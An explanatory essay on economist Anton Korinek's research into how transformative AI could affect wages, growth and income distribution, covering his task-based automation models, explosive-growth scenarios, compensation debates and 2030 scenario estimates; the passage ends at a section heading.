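# Anton Korinek's economics of transformative AI

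## Who is Anton Korinek, and what does his research ask?

Anton Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia who studies how growth, wages and the distribution of income would change if artificial intelligence (AI) did most or all of the work people do now. He turned to the subject in 2015, and in 2026 he also began to lead research on it at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In nearly all of this work, he asks what an economy looks like once human labor is no longer scarce.

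In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a summary of his research for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), Korinek (2024) approaches the question through history. Before the Industrial Revolution, land was the scarce input. Population grew to the limit of what the land could feed, so an additional worker was worth little. Once machines and factories could be multiplied and technology kept improving, labor became scarce. Wages rose, and living standards in advanced economies are now about twenty times what they were before the Industrial Revolution. If AI systems and robots can do what workers do, firms can in effect manufacture labor, and it will no longer have the scarcity that made it expensive.

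Land did not become worthless when it stopped being the bottleneck, so we cannot tell from history alone whether wages would fall outright or only lag behind everything else. Korinek expects them to fall because the machines would be direct substitutes for workers and would keep getting cheaper. He also warns against the popular idea that AI will make everything cheap, because relative prices are what matter. Computers, robots and human labor may lose value while energy, food and housing gain it, since nobody can manufacture more land. He sees wages as only part of the problem, because work is also most people's main source of income and takes up much of their time.

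Korinek works with theoretical models and scenarios because no economy transformed by AI exists yet to measure. In a September 2026 interview with Cole (2026), *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, he said that AI was still invisible in the broad economic statistics. In one study of scenarios, he and the economist Donghyun Suh compared gradual automation with AI that matches humans within 5 or 20 years.

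### A job as a bundle of tasks

Most of these models break jobs down into tasks, which can be done by a person or, once technology allows, by a machine. A hotel receptionist, for example, checks guests in, answers messages in several languages and deals with complaints. A kiosk that checks guests in without help is automation, while software that drafts a reply in Korean for the receptionist to correct and send is augmentation. The kiosk, the software, the computers it runs on and the hotel building are all capital, meaning things that somebody owns and that are used in production. The labor share is the part of national income paid for work rather than to owners of capital. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, start from a labor share of 60 percent for the United States.

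How much the receptionist loses or gains from the kiosk depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If the price of one task falls by 1 percent relative to another, the hotel uses about σ percent more of it relative to the other. Suppose the hotel spends equal amounts on check-ins and complaints, and the kiosk then cuts the cost of a check-in to a hundredth. With σ at 0.5, the hotel ends up spending about 9 percent of the combined budget on check-ins and 91 percent on complaints, which still take a person, because extra check-ins are a poor substitute for handling complaints. With σ at 2, the hotel shifts so heavily towards the cheaper task that it spends 99 percent of the budget on check-ins. A σ below 1 therefore favors workers, but only as long as there is some needed task that machines cannot do.

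Korinek and Suh define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform all the tasks humans can. Transformative AI is a looser term for AI powerful enough to change the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. AI could be transformative in this sense even if people still did some things better.

In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a 2024 draft of a research agenda, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal set no single threshold for when AI becomes transformative. They prefer to watch many indicators, from computing power and wages to interest rates. One proposed threshold is AI doing 80 percent of human tasks. They object that the list of tasks keeps changing, and that machines have probably already taken over more than 80 percent of what people did in 1800. Another proposed threshold is output growth of 30 percent a year, roughly ten times the average of the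 industrial age.

### From financial crises to AI

Korinek received his doctorate from Columbia University in 2007 and held posts at the University of Maryland and Johns Hopkins before joining the University of Virginia, according to *Anton Korinek*, his profile at Virginia's Darden School of Business. In those years he studied financial crises, particularly how emerging economies should regulate the money that flows in and out of them. He had long been interested in neural networks, and in 2015, when AI was improving quickly and he had just become a father, he decided to change fields. Cole says Korinek warned his Virginia colleagues about the switch before he joined them.

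Korinek brought one idea from his earlier work to his AI research. A pecuniary externality is a gain or loss that one person's decision causes others by changing prices or wages. These effects are common and usually harmless to the economy as a whole. When a new bakery pushes down the price of bread, the old baker loses roughly what the customers gain. But pecuniary externalities can harm the economy as a whole when markets have gaps, such as when people cannot borrow freely or insure themselves.

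Korinek and the economist Olivier Jeanne studied a case of this kind in *Excessive Volatility in Capital Flows* (2010). Borrowers in an emerging economy take loans from abroad in good times and pledge assets, such as property, as security. In a downturn they have to cut back and sell, which lowers property prices. Everyone's security is then worth less, so lenders pull back further and more borrowers have to sell. No single borrower is large enough to move prices, so none takes this spiral into account when deciding how much to borrow, and together they borrow too much. Jeanne and Korinek propose a tax on borrowing from abroad in good times, set so that each borrower faces the cost that the loan imposes on the rest.

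Korinek's later work with the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz makes a similar argument about technology firms and wages instead of borrowers and property prices. A firm that introduces a labor-saving machine may lower the pay of people who had no say in the decision. Whether this is a policy problem depends on whether anyone compensates them.

### His posts, and his employer

Korinek is a professor in both the economics department and the Darden School of Business at the University of Virginia. He helps direct the university's Economics of Transformative AI Initiative (EconTAI), which conducts research and runs scenario workshops for scholars in other fields. By early 2023 he was a fellow of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and led work on the economics of AI at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization. He also joined Anthropic's economic advisory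 council, a role he described in 2025 as unpaid.

Korinek's tie to Anthropic became much closer in March 2026, when the company named him among the founding hires of the Anthropic Institute, its new research body on the effects of powerful AI (THE Journal, *Anthropic to Study Risks and Economic Effects of Advanced AI*, 2026). Anthropic announced that he would take leave from the University of Virginia to join its economic research team and lead research on how transformative AI could reshape economic activity.

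Korinek now works for Anthropic, whose product he studies. His research is about the importance of AI, and the company has an interest in what investors, customers and governments believe about that. The job helps his research because the institute can see information that only the builders of these systems hold, but outsiders will find results based on it harder to check. Korinek and his colleagues state in their 2026 paper that the views are their own and not necessarily the company's. His main theoretical papers, from the first with Stiglitz in 2018 to the 2024 model with Suh, came out before he took the post, and any economist can rework their equations. In the newer scenarios, the assumed pace of AI progress deserves the most scrutiny because so much of the outcome depends on it.

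### Trying the machines on his own job

Korinek has tested his predictions about the automation of cognitive work on his own profession, economics. In *Language Models and Cognitive Automation for Economic Research*, Korinek (2023) tried 25 research tasks on the language models of the time, mostly a version of GPT-3, and rated each result from 1 ("experimental") to 3 ("highly useful"). He gave 13 tasks the top rating, 9 the middle one and 3 the lowest. The ratings are his own judgment as of 1 February 2023.

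Korinek asked the model to set up and solve a standard textbook problem in which a consumer with a fixed income chooses between two goods. It wrote down the right budget constraint and got two of the three conditions for the best choice right, but it made a mistake in a derivative and produced mostly nonsense after that. When he corrected that line, the model finished the solution correctly. It also correctly identified a statement by the US central bank as pointing to tighter policy, but it could not reliably identify which of two such statements was tougher. Korinek concluded that the tools suited "micro tasks," jobs too small to be worth handing to a human assistant, where an occasional mistake does little harm. He thought people were still better at judging what the models produced.

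He did not expect that advantage to last. In the same paper, he predicted that researchers would first become something like managers of AI assistants, then increasingly rubber-stamp their output. He added that economists' own cognitive work might eventually become redundant.

A revised version of the paper appeared in the *Journal of Economic Literature* as *Generative AI for Economic Research* (Korinek, 2023), and he published updates in June 2024, December 2024 and August 2025. Mathematics, the category in which he had found language models weakest, was the first to change. In *LLMs Learn to Collaborate and Reason*, Korinek (2024) found that OpenAI's o1, a model trained to work through problems in steps, no longer made the mistakes he had recorded in older systems. He began to worry that if papers become easy to write, evaluating them will become the bottleneck. He also suggested that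 some projects might be worth postponing until better tools arrived.

By the following summer he was writing about agents, systems that plan a task, use tools such as web search and carry out many steps on their own. *AI Agents for Economic Research* (Korinek, 2025) showed economists how to build agents by describing what they wanted in plain English. He reported literature reviews that had taken weeks now took less than an hour. The agents still invented citations, carried errors from one step to the next and misapplied economic theory in research-level work, and he did not think they could investigate independently. The table lists his 2023 ratings alongside the type of system he recommended for each area in 2025.

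| Area | Highly useful (2023) | Useful (2023) | Experimental (2023) | Best suited in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideation | 2 | 1 | 0 | Reasoning models |
| Writing | 5 | 0 | 0 | Ordinary language models |
| Background research | 3 | 1 | 1 | Agents |
| Coding | 1 | 3 | 0 | Reasoning models |
| Data analysis | 2 | 3 | 0 | Agents |
| Mathematics | 0 | 1 | 2 | Reasoning models |

All of this, including the 2025 update, is now out of date as a guide to current systems. It also calls for slight caution, because Korinek described Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as by some measures the most powerful agent of recent months in the same paper that disclosed his seat on Anthropic's council. Even without that judgment, the trend toward giving models larger tasks is clear enough. In 2023 he would trust a model with little more than micro tasks, but for the 2026 scenarios he and his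 co-authors used Claude as a research and writing assistant.

### A research program for other economists

Korinek has also spent much effort on getting other economists to work on the question. His main partners are Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto and Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford. A workshop at Asilomar in California in March 2024 fed into their research agenda, in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues pose sixteen questions. Some are familiar ones with new stakes, such as what will limit growth and whether inequality will widen. Others lie well outside ordinary economics: who will hold power if a few companies or countries control the technology, how to weigh economic benefits against risks to human survival, and how people would keep a sense of worth without needed work. The agenda groups them under nine "grand challenges":

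- economic growth
- innovation
- income distribution
- concentration of decision-making power
- geopolitics and the world economy
- information and knowledge
- AI safety
- human well-being
- the transition itself

In September 2025 the three held an NBER conference at Stanford. Brynjolfsson asked the participants to assume that huge numbers of AIs at the level of top human experts already existed, and to work out what would follow in their own fields. Largely for that reason, the papers are about what would happen if such AI arrived, and they offer little evidence on whether or when it will.

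Sixteen of the studies make up *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2026), which Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek edited. The NBER's page for the book is dated 4 September 2026, while the Portobello Bookshop's listing gave 21 September for the hardback. The book is easily confused with the December 2025 volume of the *Digitalist Papers*, a collection of 21 essays on the same subject that the three edited with Daniel Susskind and Alex Pentland (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026).

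The contributors to the NBER book disagree about where AI will lead. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek report in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* that Pascual Restrepo expects labor's share of income to approach zero in the long run. Benjamin Jones emphasizes bottlenecks, arguing that even with unlimited machine intelligence, research must wait for physical experiments, regulators' approval and people willing to adopt the results. He concludes that innovation benefits more from AI that does many tasks adequately than from AI that is brilliant at a few.

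Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre reach a milder conclusion about American workers today. Many of those most exposed to AI are also well placed to adapt if they lose their jobs. The worrying group is the 7.2 million workers with high exposure and little capacity to adapt, many of whom do clerical and administrative work. These findings are largely compatible with Restrepo's, because adapting to job loss usually means finding another job, and in Restrepo's long run machines can do that job too.

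## What happens to wages and growth as machines take over human tasks?

Workers who lose their jobs to machines can look for work that machines cannot yet do, but even if they find it, it may pay badly. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) built a model in which wages can collapse while many tasks still require a person.

Korinek and Suh break work into much smaller pieces than those in a job description. Teaching economics involves recalling theories, preparing slides, reading students' faces and grading problem sets, and each of those breaks down further. They rank the pieces by complexity, which they prefer to measure by how much computation a machine needs. How hard a task feels to us is a poor guide to its rank. Adding two numbers takes a computer one operation, while walking over uneven ground takes an enormous number.

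The automation index is the highest task complexity that machines can handle at a given time, and it rises exponentially, as computing power has. Machines or people can do the tasks below the index, but only people can do those above it. The model sets σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, below 1, so doing more of the automated tasks cannot easily make up for doing fewer of the human ones.

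### When labor stops being scarce

Picture all the capital spread evenly over the tasks that machines can do, and all the workers spread evenly over the rest. As long as each automated task has more capital than each human task has labor, labor is the scarcer input and earns more. Automation narrows the gap from both sides, because it spreads capital over more tasks and crowds workers into fewer. The gap closes when the automated share of tasks, Φ, reaches

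Φ = (K/L) / (1 + K/L)

Here K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labor, measured in units that do equal work on any task both can do. Labor stops being scarce once machines can do 50 percent of tasks if K/L is 1, or 91 percent if K/L is 10.

Past this threshold, the human-only tasks can't usefully employ every worker, so some workers do tasks that machines can also do. Everyone in the model still has work, but employers will pay a unit of labor on these shared tasks only what a unit of capital earns. Workers on the human-only tasks earn no more than that, because others would switch into any task that paid better.

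Wages can rise through most of the automation process and then fall quickly. In an example with K/L at 10 and σ at 0.2, wages rise until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks. From around 83 percent, they drop steeply, losing about 85 percent of their value. A forecast based only on the first 80 percent would have missed this drop.

### The race between automation and capital

Capital grows too, and more capital pushes the threshold up. The simulated economy starts with machines able to do 61 percent of tasks and a threshold of 82 percent, so what matters is which of the two moves faster. Korinek and Suh work this out for an economy where machines take over a constant percentage of the remaining human tasks each year, so that the tasks never quite run out. With σ at 0.5 and capital able to grow by 18 percent a year in the long run, the results are:

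- Automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks a year gives wage growth of 2 percent.
- Automating 9 percent gives the maximum, 18 percent.
- Automating 12 percent gives 12 percent.
- Above 18 percent, wages collapse to what a unit of capital earns.

Up to 9 percent, the speed of automation determines how fast the economy grows. There is enough capital to take over the newly automated tasks, and workers can concentrate on the others. Above 9 percent, capital cannot grow fast enough to do this. At 12 percent, wages still grow quickly, but output grows by 18 percent, so labor's share of income shrinks toward zero. The March 2024 text states that the share goes to one in this case, but its own growth rates contradict this. The 18 percent is an illustration rather than a forecast, since it requires people to invest 56 percent of output.

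In the paper's original abstract, Korinek and Suh wrote that wages could rise forever if the supply of very complex tasks had a "sufficiently thick" tail. On the NBER's page, the condition is now that automation proceeds "sufficiently slowly." The new wording fits the mathematics better because the yearly rate of automation depends on both how quickly the tasks thin out at high complexity and how quickly the index rises. Even a thick tail therefore won't keep wages rising if computing advances fast enough.

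The paper then simulates four scenarios. Two of them reach full automation, one in 20 years and the other in 5, which are the ends of the range that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023.

| Scenario | Tasks left to people | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1 percent a year | Rise roughly in step with output |
| Baseline AGI | None after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
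| Aggressive AGI | None after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many go quickly, but a long tail stays | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

Output grows by about 2 percent a year under business as usual and eventually by 18 percent in the AGI scenarios. In the last scenario, wages recover because capital catches up with automation and labor becomes scarce again.

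With the paper's starting values, the wage falls from about 1.4 units before the collapse to 0.5 after it, a loss of nearly two thirds. That figure deserves little weight. Trammell and Korinek (2023) point out in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey revised in September 2025, that two versions of such a model can fit today's data equally well but predict quite different wages after full automation. The model also has a single household that does all the work and owns all the capital. This household gains more in returns on capital than it loses in wages, so the model cannot show who becomes poor.

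### Scarce minerals, automated research and new jobs

Korinek and Suh's first extension makes the outlook for wages worse. It assumes that a tenth of income goes to something nobody can make more of, such as minerals. Each additional machine then adds less output, and investment eventually stops while automation continues. Even in the business-as-usual scenario, wages peak after about 10 years and labor loses its scarcity after 25. It is less clear how soon this could matter. Trammell and Korinek put the share of income going to natural resources below 5 percent, say it has not risen appreciably, and doubt that a hard limit on resources will bind in the foreseeable future.

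Letting machines do research has the opposite effect. After the collapse, a unit of labor still earns only what a unit of capital earns, but better technology makes both more productive, so wages start growing again. In the simulation, the economy reaches a growth singularity shortly after year 10. Korinek and Suh did not model both extensions together, but they expect rapid technological progress at first, with fixed factors eventually holding back both production and new ideas.

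Many economists would object that the list of tasks is not fixed, because technology has always created new jobs. Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs recombine old tasks. A prompt engineer, for example, decides what output is wanted, writes an instruction, reads the result and judges whether to try again. People could do these things long before AI systems existed. Trammell and Korinek add that humans have a finite set of abilities, so machines that match all of them could also do any job invented later.

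This answers the objection for the long run but not for the transition. A new job can rely heavily on tasks that are still hard for machines, and so raise the demand for people even if none of its tasks are new. The model excludes this possibility by holding the mix of tasks constant. Trammell and Korinek themselves warn that extrapolating from today's lists of occupational tasks may make full automation look closer than it is.

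### Does comparative advantage protect wages?

Trade theory offers another reason for optimism. Even if one country is better at making everything, both countries gain when each concentrates on what it does relatively best. By analogy, people should keep worthwhile jobs even if machines are better at everything. Korinek and Suh's model supports the prediction that people will have jobs, since they keep working past the threshold, but it does not guarantee that those jobs will pay well.

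Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants to explain when wages would hold up. If immigrants have the same mix of skills as natives, wages return to their old level once there is enough equipment for everyone. If their skills differ, natives gain as a group, although some occupations may lose. But the comparison holds only if labor and capital are the only inputs and better robots do not draw capital away from workers. When land is scarce, robots compete for it. When robots become profitable enough, investors build them instead of the equipment that makes people productive, and wages can fall while output grows. Trammell and Korinek conclude that one cannot yet tell from theory whether total wages would rise or fall.

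The economist Pascual Restrepo, who like Korinek has sat on Anthropic's economic advisory council, disputes the trade argument in *We Won't be Missed* (2025), his chapter for the NBER book. He notes that in the textbook example only one of the two countries has to specialize. A large enough country makes both goods, and its costs set their prices. With enough computing power, AI is in the same position as that country. It takes on all "bottleneck" work, which is work that growth requires, such as producing energy. A person's wage then cannot exceed the cost of the computing power that would replace them. Some "supplementary" work, perhaps hospitality or live performance, may stay entirely human, but only because people do it for less than the computing would cost.

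Wages can stay positive while labor's share of income falls toward zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^15 and 10^18 operations a second, or at most about 10^28 for everyone alive. The world's computers might one day perform 10^54. He puts their current capacity at around 10^21, so that limit is very distant.

Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high after AGI as before it. He reasons that workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce as they used to, so the market has to pay them at least that much. This seems to contradict Korinek and Suh's collapse, but Restrepo's economy before AGI contains no machines. His guarantee therefore covers only what people could earn without machines, and wages in Korinek and Suh's model fall to exactly that level. Workers today earn more because they have equipment. In a zone without AI, they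 would have to pay rent for it that matches the much higher returns capital could by then earn elsewhere.

### How fast could the economy grow?

Trammell and Korinek also classify the ways AI could affect growth. The mildest acceleration they describe is a higher but steady growth rate, which occurs if machines can do all the work of production while natural resources keep a fixed share of income. Growth then equals the rate of technological progress divided by that share. If technology improved by 1 percent a year and the resource share were 5 percent, output would grow by 20 percent a year. The same formula gives about 1.5 percent today, when labor and other inputs that do not accumulate take about two thirds of income.

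Without the resource limit, growth speeds up every year. Robots build more robots, and steady technological progress makes each generation better at it, so their number might double in the first year and triple in the second. Output becomes enormous but remains finite at every date.

A growth singularity requires technological progress to accelerate as well. Whether it does depends on λ, which measures how much faster research goes with more researchers, and β, which measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. If machines do the research but people are still essential in production, growth explodes only when λ exceeds β. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate that λ is a third of β for the whole economy. The ratio of λ to β may be about 5 for semiconductors, and it seems to be above 1 for AI software.

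Automating production as well makes a singularity much easier to reach, because better technology then produces more machines, which do more research. The condition becomes λ/(1 − α) > β, where α is capital's share of income from production. If α is 0.95, the left side is 20 times λ, so even Bloom's low estimate easily meets the condition. No real economy can produce an infinite amount. Trammell and Korinek expect natural resources to become a tighter constraint eventually, though perhaps only after a long period of accelerating growth.

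### AI that speeds up AI research

In his most recent work on growth, Korinek studies what happens if automation starts in the AI companies' own research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, models several research sectors in which progress in one speeds up progress in the others. Better software can speed up chip design, and better chips can run more automated software researchers. Higher economic output also pays for more research, which creates a second feedback loop. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

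Sustaining technological progress can require more and more researchers. Phillips and Korinek (2026), in the podcast episode *Will AI transform economic growth?*, say that doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years has taken about 8 percent more researchers each year. A human workforce cannot grow at that rate forever, but an artificial one might. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world, if software were as efficient as the brain. That capacity has been doubling about every ten months.

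In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. Their basic setup makes a singularity easier to reach because it assumes that more work by AI can compensate for work that only people can do.

Charles Jones, who wrote the September 2026 scenarios with Korinek and colleagues, has long stressed that the tasks hardest to automate hold back the whole economy. With Christopher Tonetti, he argues that while people remain the bottleneck, each additional AI worker adds less than the last and growth gradually slows. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a World Commerce Review column by Davidson and his co-authors, accepts that such bottlenecks are important but argues that growth can still explode if machines take over new tasks fast enough.

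In Korinek and Suh's model, which includes bottlenecks, even unlimited capital would raise output by only about half if machines could do 61 percent of tasks. If they could do 90 percent, it could raise output to about 23 times the starting level. Jones's point about bottlenecks is therefore compatible with very rapid growth, provided the share of tasks that only humans can do keeps shrinking.

Restrepo's model produces no singularity even when AI does all the science. Computing power grows at a rate set outside the model, and output grows faster than computing power by a constant margin. In the model by Davidson and colleagues, higher output funds further research. The two predictions differ largely because the models make different assumptions about investment.

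Daron Acemoglu's forecast is far lower than any of these. He multiplied the share of jobs that AI affects by the share of their tasks it can do and by the saving on each task, and concluded that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points to annual growth. In a discussion with Phillips, Korinek called the estimate reasonable for the AI of 2024 but said it left out later progress and AI's contribution to AI research.

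That feedback has begun. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. This is well short of the full automation of software research that the six-year simulation assumes. Davidson and his co-authors calculate that if the feedback is only just strong enough to produce explosive growth, the acceleration can take decades to become visible.

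## Who gains and who loses as AI spreads?

The single household in Korinek and Suh's model can absorb a collapse in wages, but most real households live mainly on wages. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, a 2017 working paper that became a book chapter in 2019, Korinek and Stiglitz argue that an innovation that replaces workers can often leave everyone better off, but only if someone compensates the people who lose.

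### The insurance nobody could buy

Korinek and Stiglitz regard compensation for displaced workers as a substitute for a missing insurance market. If people could buy insurance before they knew whether they would be inventors or workers, many would insure against a machine making their skills worthless. Those who turned out to profit from the machine would pay those who lost, so innovation would benefit everybody. These payments would look exactly like redistribution. Korinek brought this argument about pecuniary externalities from his work on financial crises.

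Workers have no insurance against losing income to AI. They would have had to buy it before anyone thought AI likely, perhaps before they were born, because by now the premium would be high. It is also hard to write a contract about something nobody has invented yet. The natural sellers are the innovators, but they know more than workers about what is coming, and they would have little reason to innovate if they had signed away all the proceeds.

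If redistribution after an innovation costs nothing and markets otherwise work well, the innovation can always benefit everyone, because the winners gain more than the losers lose. If redistribution is costly, the gains may not be enough to compensate the losers, and workers then have good reason to oppose the innovation. Korinek and Stiglitz call the Luddites, the English textile workers who fought automation, rational in this sense.

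When markets work badly, even redistribution that costs nothing may not be enough to prevent losses. Korinek and Stiglitz give the example of improvements in farming around the start of the twentieth century, which pushed down crop prices and farm incomes. Many farmers could not borrow the money to move to the cities. They also bought fewer factory goods, so city workers suffered too.

In a simple model, the workers' losses go to the owners of capital. Output is Y = F(K, H + M), where K is capital, H is human labor and M is machine labor that does the same work. One more unit of machine labor adds to output exactly what it earns. It also makes capital scarcer relative to labor, which lowers the wage, and the owners of capital gain exactly what the existing labor loses. They did nothing to earn this gain, so a government could tax it and compensate workers without discouraging investment,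 provided it could tell old capital from new.

In the long run, people can build more capital, and wages may then hold steady even as labor's share of income goes to zero. If land runs short, however, landowners collect the gains and real wages fall. A tax on land does not reduce the amount of land, so it can again fund compensation without waste. Korinek and Stiglitz worry more that innovators who have grown very rich may use their political influence to resist paying.

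### How machines can cause unemployment

Korinek and Stiglitz argue that the number of jobs in an economy isn't fixed, because new technology creates income that can support new ones. But they see two ways technology can still put people out of work.

Wages may not fall far enough for everyone to find a job, and the resulting unemployment can be permanent. Workers who think a pay cut is unfair may put in less effort, so a firm can do better by paying more than the going rate and hiring fewer people. In a worse case, the going rate falls below the cost of living, and workers paid that little could not stay fit to work.

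Jobs may also disappear faster than people can move into new ones. Korinek and Stiglitz think this happened in the Great Depression, when progress in agriculture left farm workers stranded until the Second World War drew them into the cities and trained them for factory work. Economists have other explanations of the Depression, but the difficulty of moving large numbers of people between occupations is central to Korinek's latest estimates.

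### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues divide American workers into two groups in their September 2026 scenarios. Cognitive occupations, which cover management, professional, sales and office work, account for 62 percent of employment. All other workers, including electricians and cooks, do work that AI does not directly affect in the model.

The paper describes AI with five inputs: the share of the economy's tasks it can affect, how often people use it for those tasks, how much it raises productivity when they do, how much of that use is automation, and how many new human tasks appear for each one automated. The paper estimates that in mid-2026 AI can affect 14 percent of tasks and people use it for a tenth of the work on those tasks, or 1.4 percent of all work. The 14 percent comes from data on the use of Claude in late 2025, and the paper calls it conservative.

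By 2030, AI raises productivity on the work it affects by about 35 percent in the modest scenario, 57 percent in the substantial one and 120 percent in the extreme one. One new human task appears for every two automated in the modest scenario and for every four in the substantial one, while none appear in the extreme scenario. The table gives GDP and wages relative to an economy without AI, in which GDP grows by 2 percent a year.

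| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Automated part of that work | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labor share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Wages in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

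Workers as a whole earn almost the same in the extreme scenario as they would without AI. For every 100 units of output in the economy without AI, labor receives 60. In the extreme scenario, output is 132 units and labor receives 45 percent of it, or about 60 units. The owners of capital receive the entire increase, so their income is 81 percent higher. Among workers, total pay in cognitive occupations is 31 percent lower, and the other occupations together gain nearly as much as the cognitive ones lose, because their labor has become relatively scarce.

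This balance depends heavily on how much the supply of capital grows when its rental price rises. Korinek and colleagues assume that a 1 percent rise in the price increases the supply by 3 percent. If the supply grew by only 1 percent, their results imply that labor income in the extreme scenario would be about a sixth lower than without AI. If unlimited capital were available at an unchanged price, labor income would be about a sixth higher than without AI.

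The unemployment figures depend on how quickly pay adjusts, much as Korinek and Stiglitz argued. The main results assume that cognitive wages move halfway each year toward the level at which everyone would have a job. If wages adjusted at once, they would be 42 percent lower in the extreme scenario, but only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If moving halfway took seven years, cognitive wages would be slightly higher than without AI, but 24 percent of these workers would be unemployed.

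### What Americans expect

Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to the scenarios. For comparison, they surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. The median respondent expected AI to match skilled professionals on six of eight listed tasks by 2030, but thought people would use it for only 40 percent of the work it could do. Respondents also expected a displaced worker to need about eight months to find a job in a new occupation, whereas a normal job search takes about three.

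With these answers as inputs, the model gives a median GDP gain of 8.6 percent and unemployment of 4.6 percent, close to the substantial scenario. For the middle half of respondents, the implied GDP gain ranges from 3 to 19 percent. These results come from the 3,259 people who answered every question, so they leave out most of those who were unsure. They are evidence about public opinion, but weak evidence about what AI will do.

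### What the model leaves out

The large gains for manual workers depend on the model's omission of advances in robotics, which is also largely why it stops in 2030. If capable robots arrived, they could do to electricians what software does to accountants in the extreme scenario. The model also omits the possibility that people who lose their jobs spend less, causing others to lose theirs. In the model, displaced workers who find a job in the other group immediately earn the full wage there, although real workers who change occupation often take a pay cut.

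AI also contributes very little to research in the model, adding only 0.6 percent to the stock of ideas by 2030 even in the extreme scenario. The authors consider their estimate of this contribution a likely lower bound. In the model, AI raises research spending only by the same percentage as it raises GDP, and new ideas do not speed up automation. The model therefore cannot produce the explosive growth in Korinek's paper with Davidson and colleagues.

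Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the web page that accompanies the paper, lists objections from economists who read a draft. Some doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink. Others thought the extreme scenario was a thought experiment, or that the modest one understated what the data already show. Several wanted a clearer statement that the model leaves out the extra demand from building data centers. In response to earlier comments, the authors had already changed the model to let returns to capital rise and the wages of the two groups diverge. Without those changes, the model would have been much less useful for studying who loses.

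### Could the winners pay the losers?

In the extreme scenario, the growth in output is more than enough to compensate cognitive workers for their losses. Without AI, they would earn about 37 of every 100 units of output. With it, they earn nearly 12 units less, while total output rises by 32 units. Making up their loss would take about 9 percent of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare together. Korinek and colleagues note that no country has ever made transfers of that size in response to technological change.

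Compensating workers could be harder if AI raises productivity less. In one variant, AI automates aggressively but raises productivity only as much as in the substantial scenario, and capital expands slowly. GDP is 7.2 percent higher, and compensating cognitive workers would take 84 percent of the gain. If a fifth of that money were lost in redistribution, none of the gain would be left over. This is the case of costly redistribution that Korinek and Stiglitz described.

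The economist Alex Tabarrok finds the paper too gloomy about compensation. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, agrees that a falling labor share need not mean falling labor income, and gives three reasons why adjustment should be easier:

- Much of it can happen as accountants retire and young people train as nurses instead, so fewer people have to change careers.
- Governments can shift taxes from labor to consumption. With labor's share at 45 percent, each dollar shifted saves workers 55 cents, because owners of capital pay the rest of the consumption tax.
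- Governments have found large sums before. US unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020, and Britain's one-time compensation to slaveowners came to about 5 percent.

Tabarrok admits that retirement and entry will do little by 2030, when the extreme scenario has removed more than a fifth of cognitive jobs. The tax shift would help people in work, but he accepts that the unemployed would still need payments. His precedents were temporary and smaller than 9 percent of GDP, and the British money went to slaveowners rather than to the people they had enslaved. That example fits Korinek and Stiglitz's worry that political power decides who receives compensation.

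Tabarrok also ran the model forward ten years and found that only the modest scenario would require a net transfer to labor as a whole. But the model was originally run over a much shorter period because it leaves out robots, which matter a great deal over ten years.

### What the data of late 2026 can tell us

So far, productivity figures look unremarkable. Output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of the range of the past two years (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...*). In the model's economy without AI, output per worker grows by about 1.7 percent a year. These numbers cannot rule out any of the scenarios, because almost all of the difference between them appears after 2027.

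The International Business Times (2026), in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...*, reported that employee pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter. This is a narrower measure than the paper's labor share, which is 56.1 percent in the substantial scenario, because it leaves out what self-employed people earn from their work. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that the country has passed that scenario. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* gives a different figure for workers' share of income, a record low of 53 percent in the second quarter.

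The decline in labor's share matches the direction of the scenarios, but the share had been falling for decades before modern AI, so the speed of the decline is a better test. In the substantial scenario, the share drops by about one percentage point a year, whereas it fell by only slightly more than four points in total over the four decades after 1980. Korinek told Axios that the next year or two would show how quickly AI's capabilities, use and productivity gains were growing.

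### Countries that compete on cheap labor

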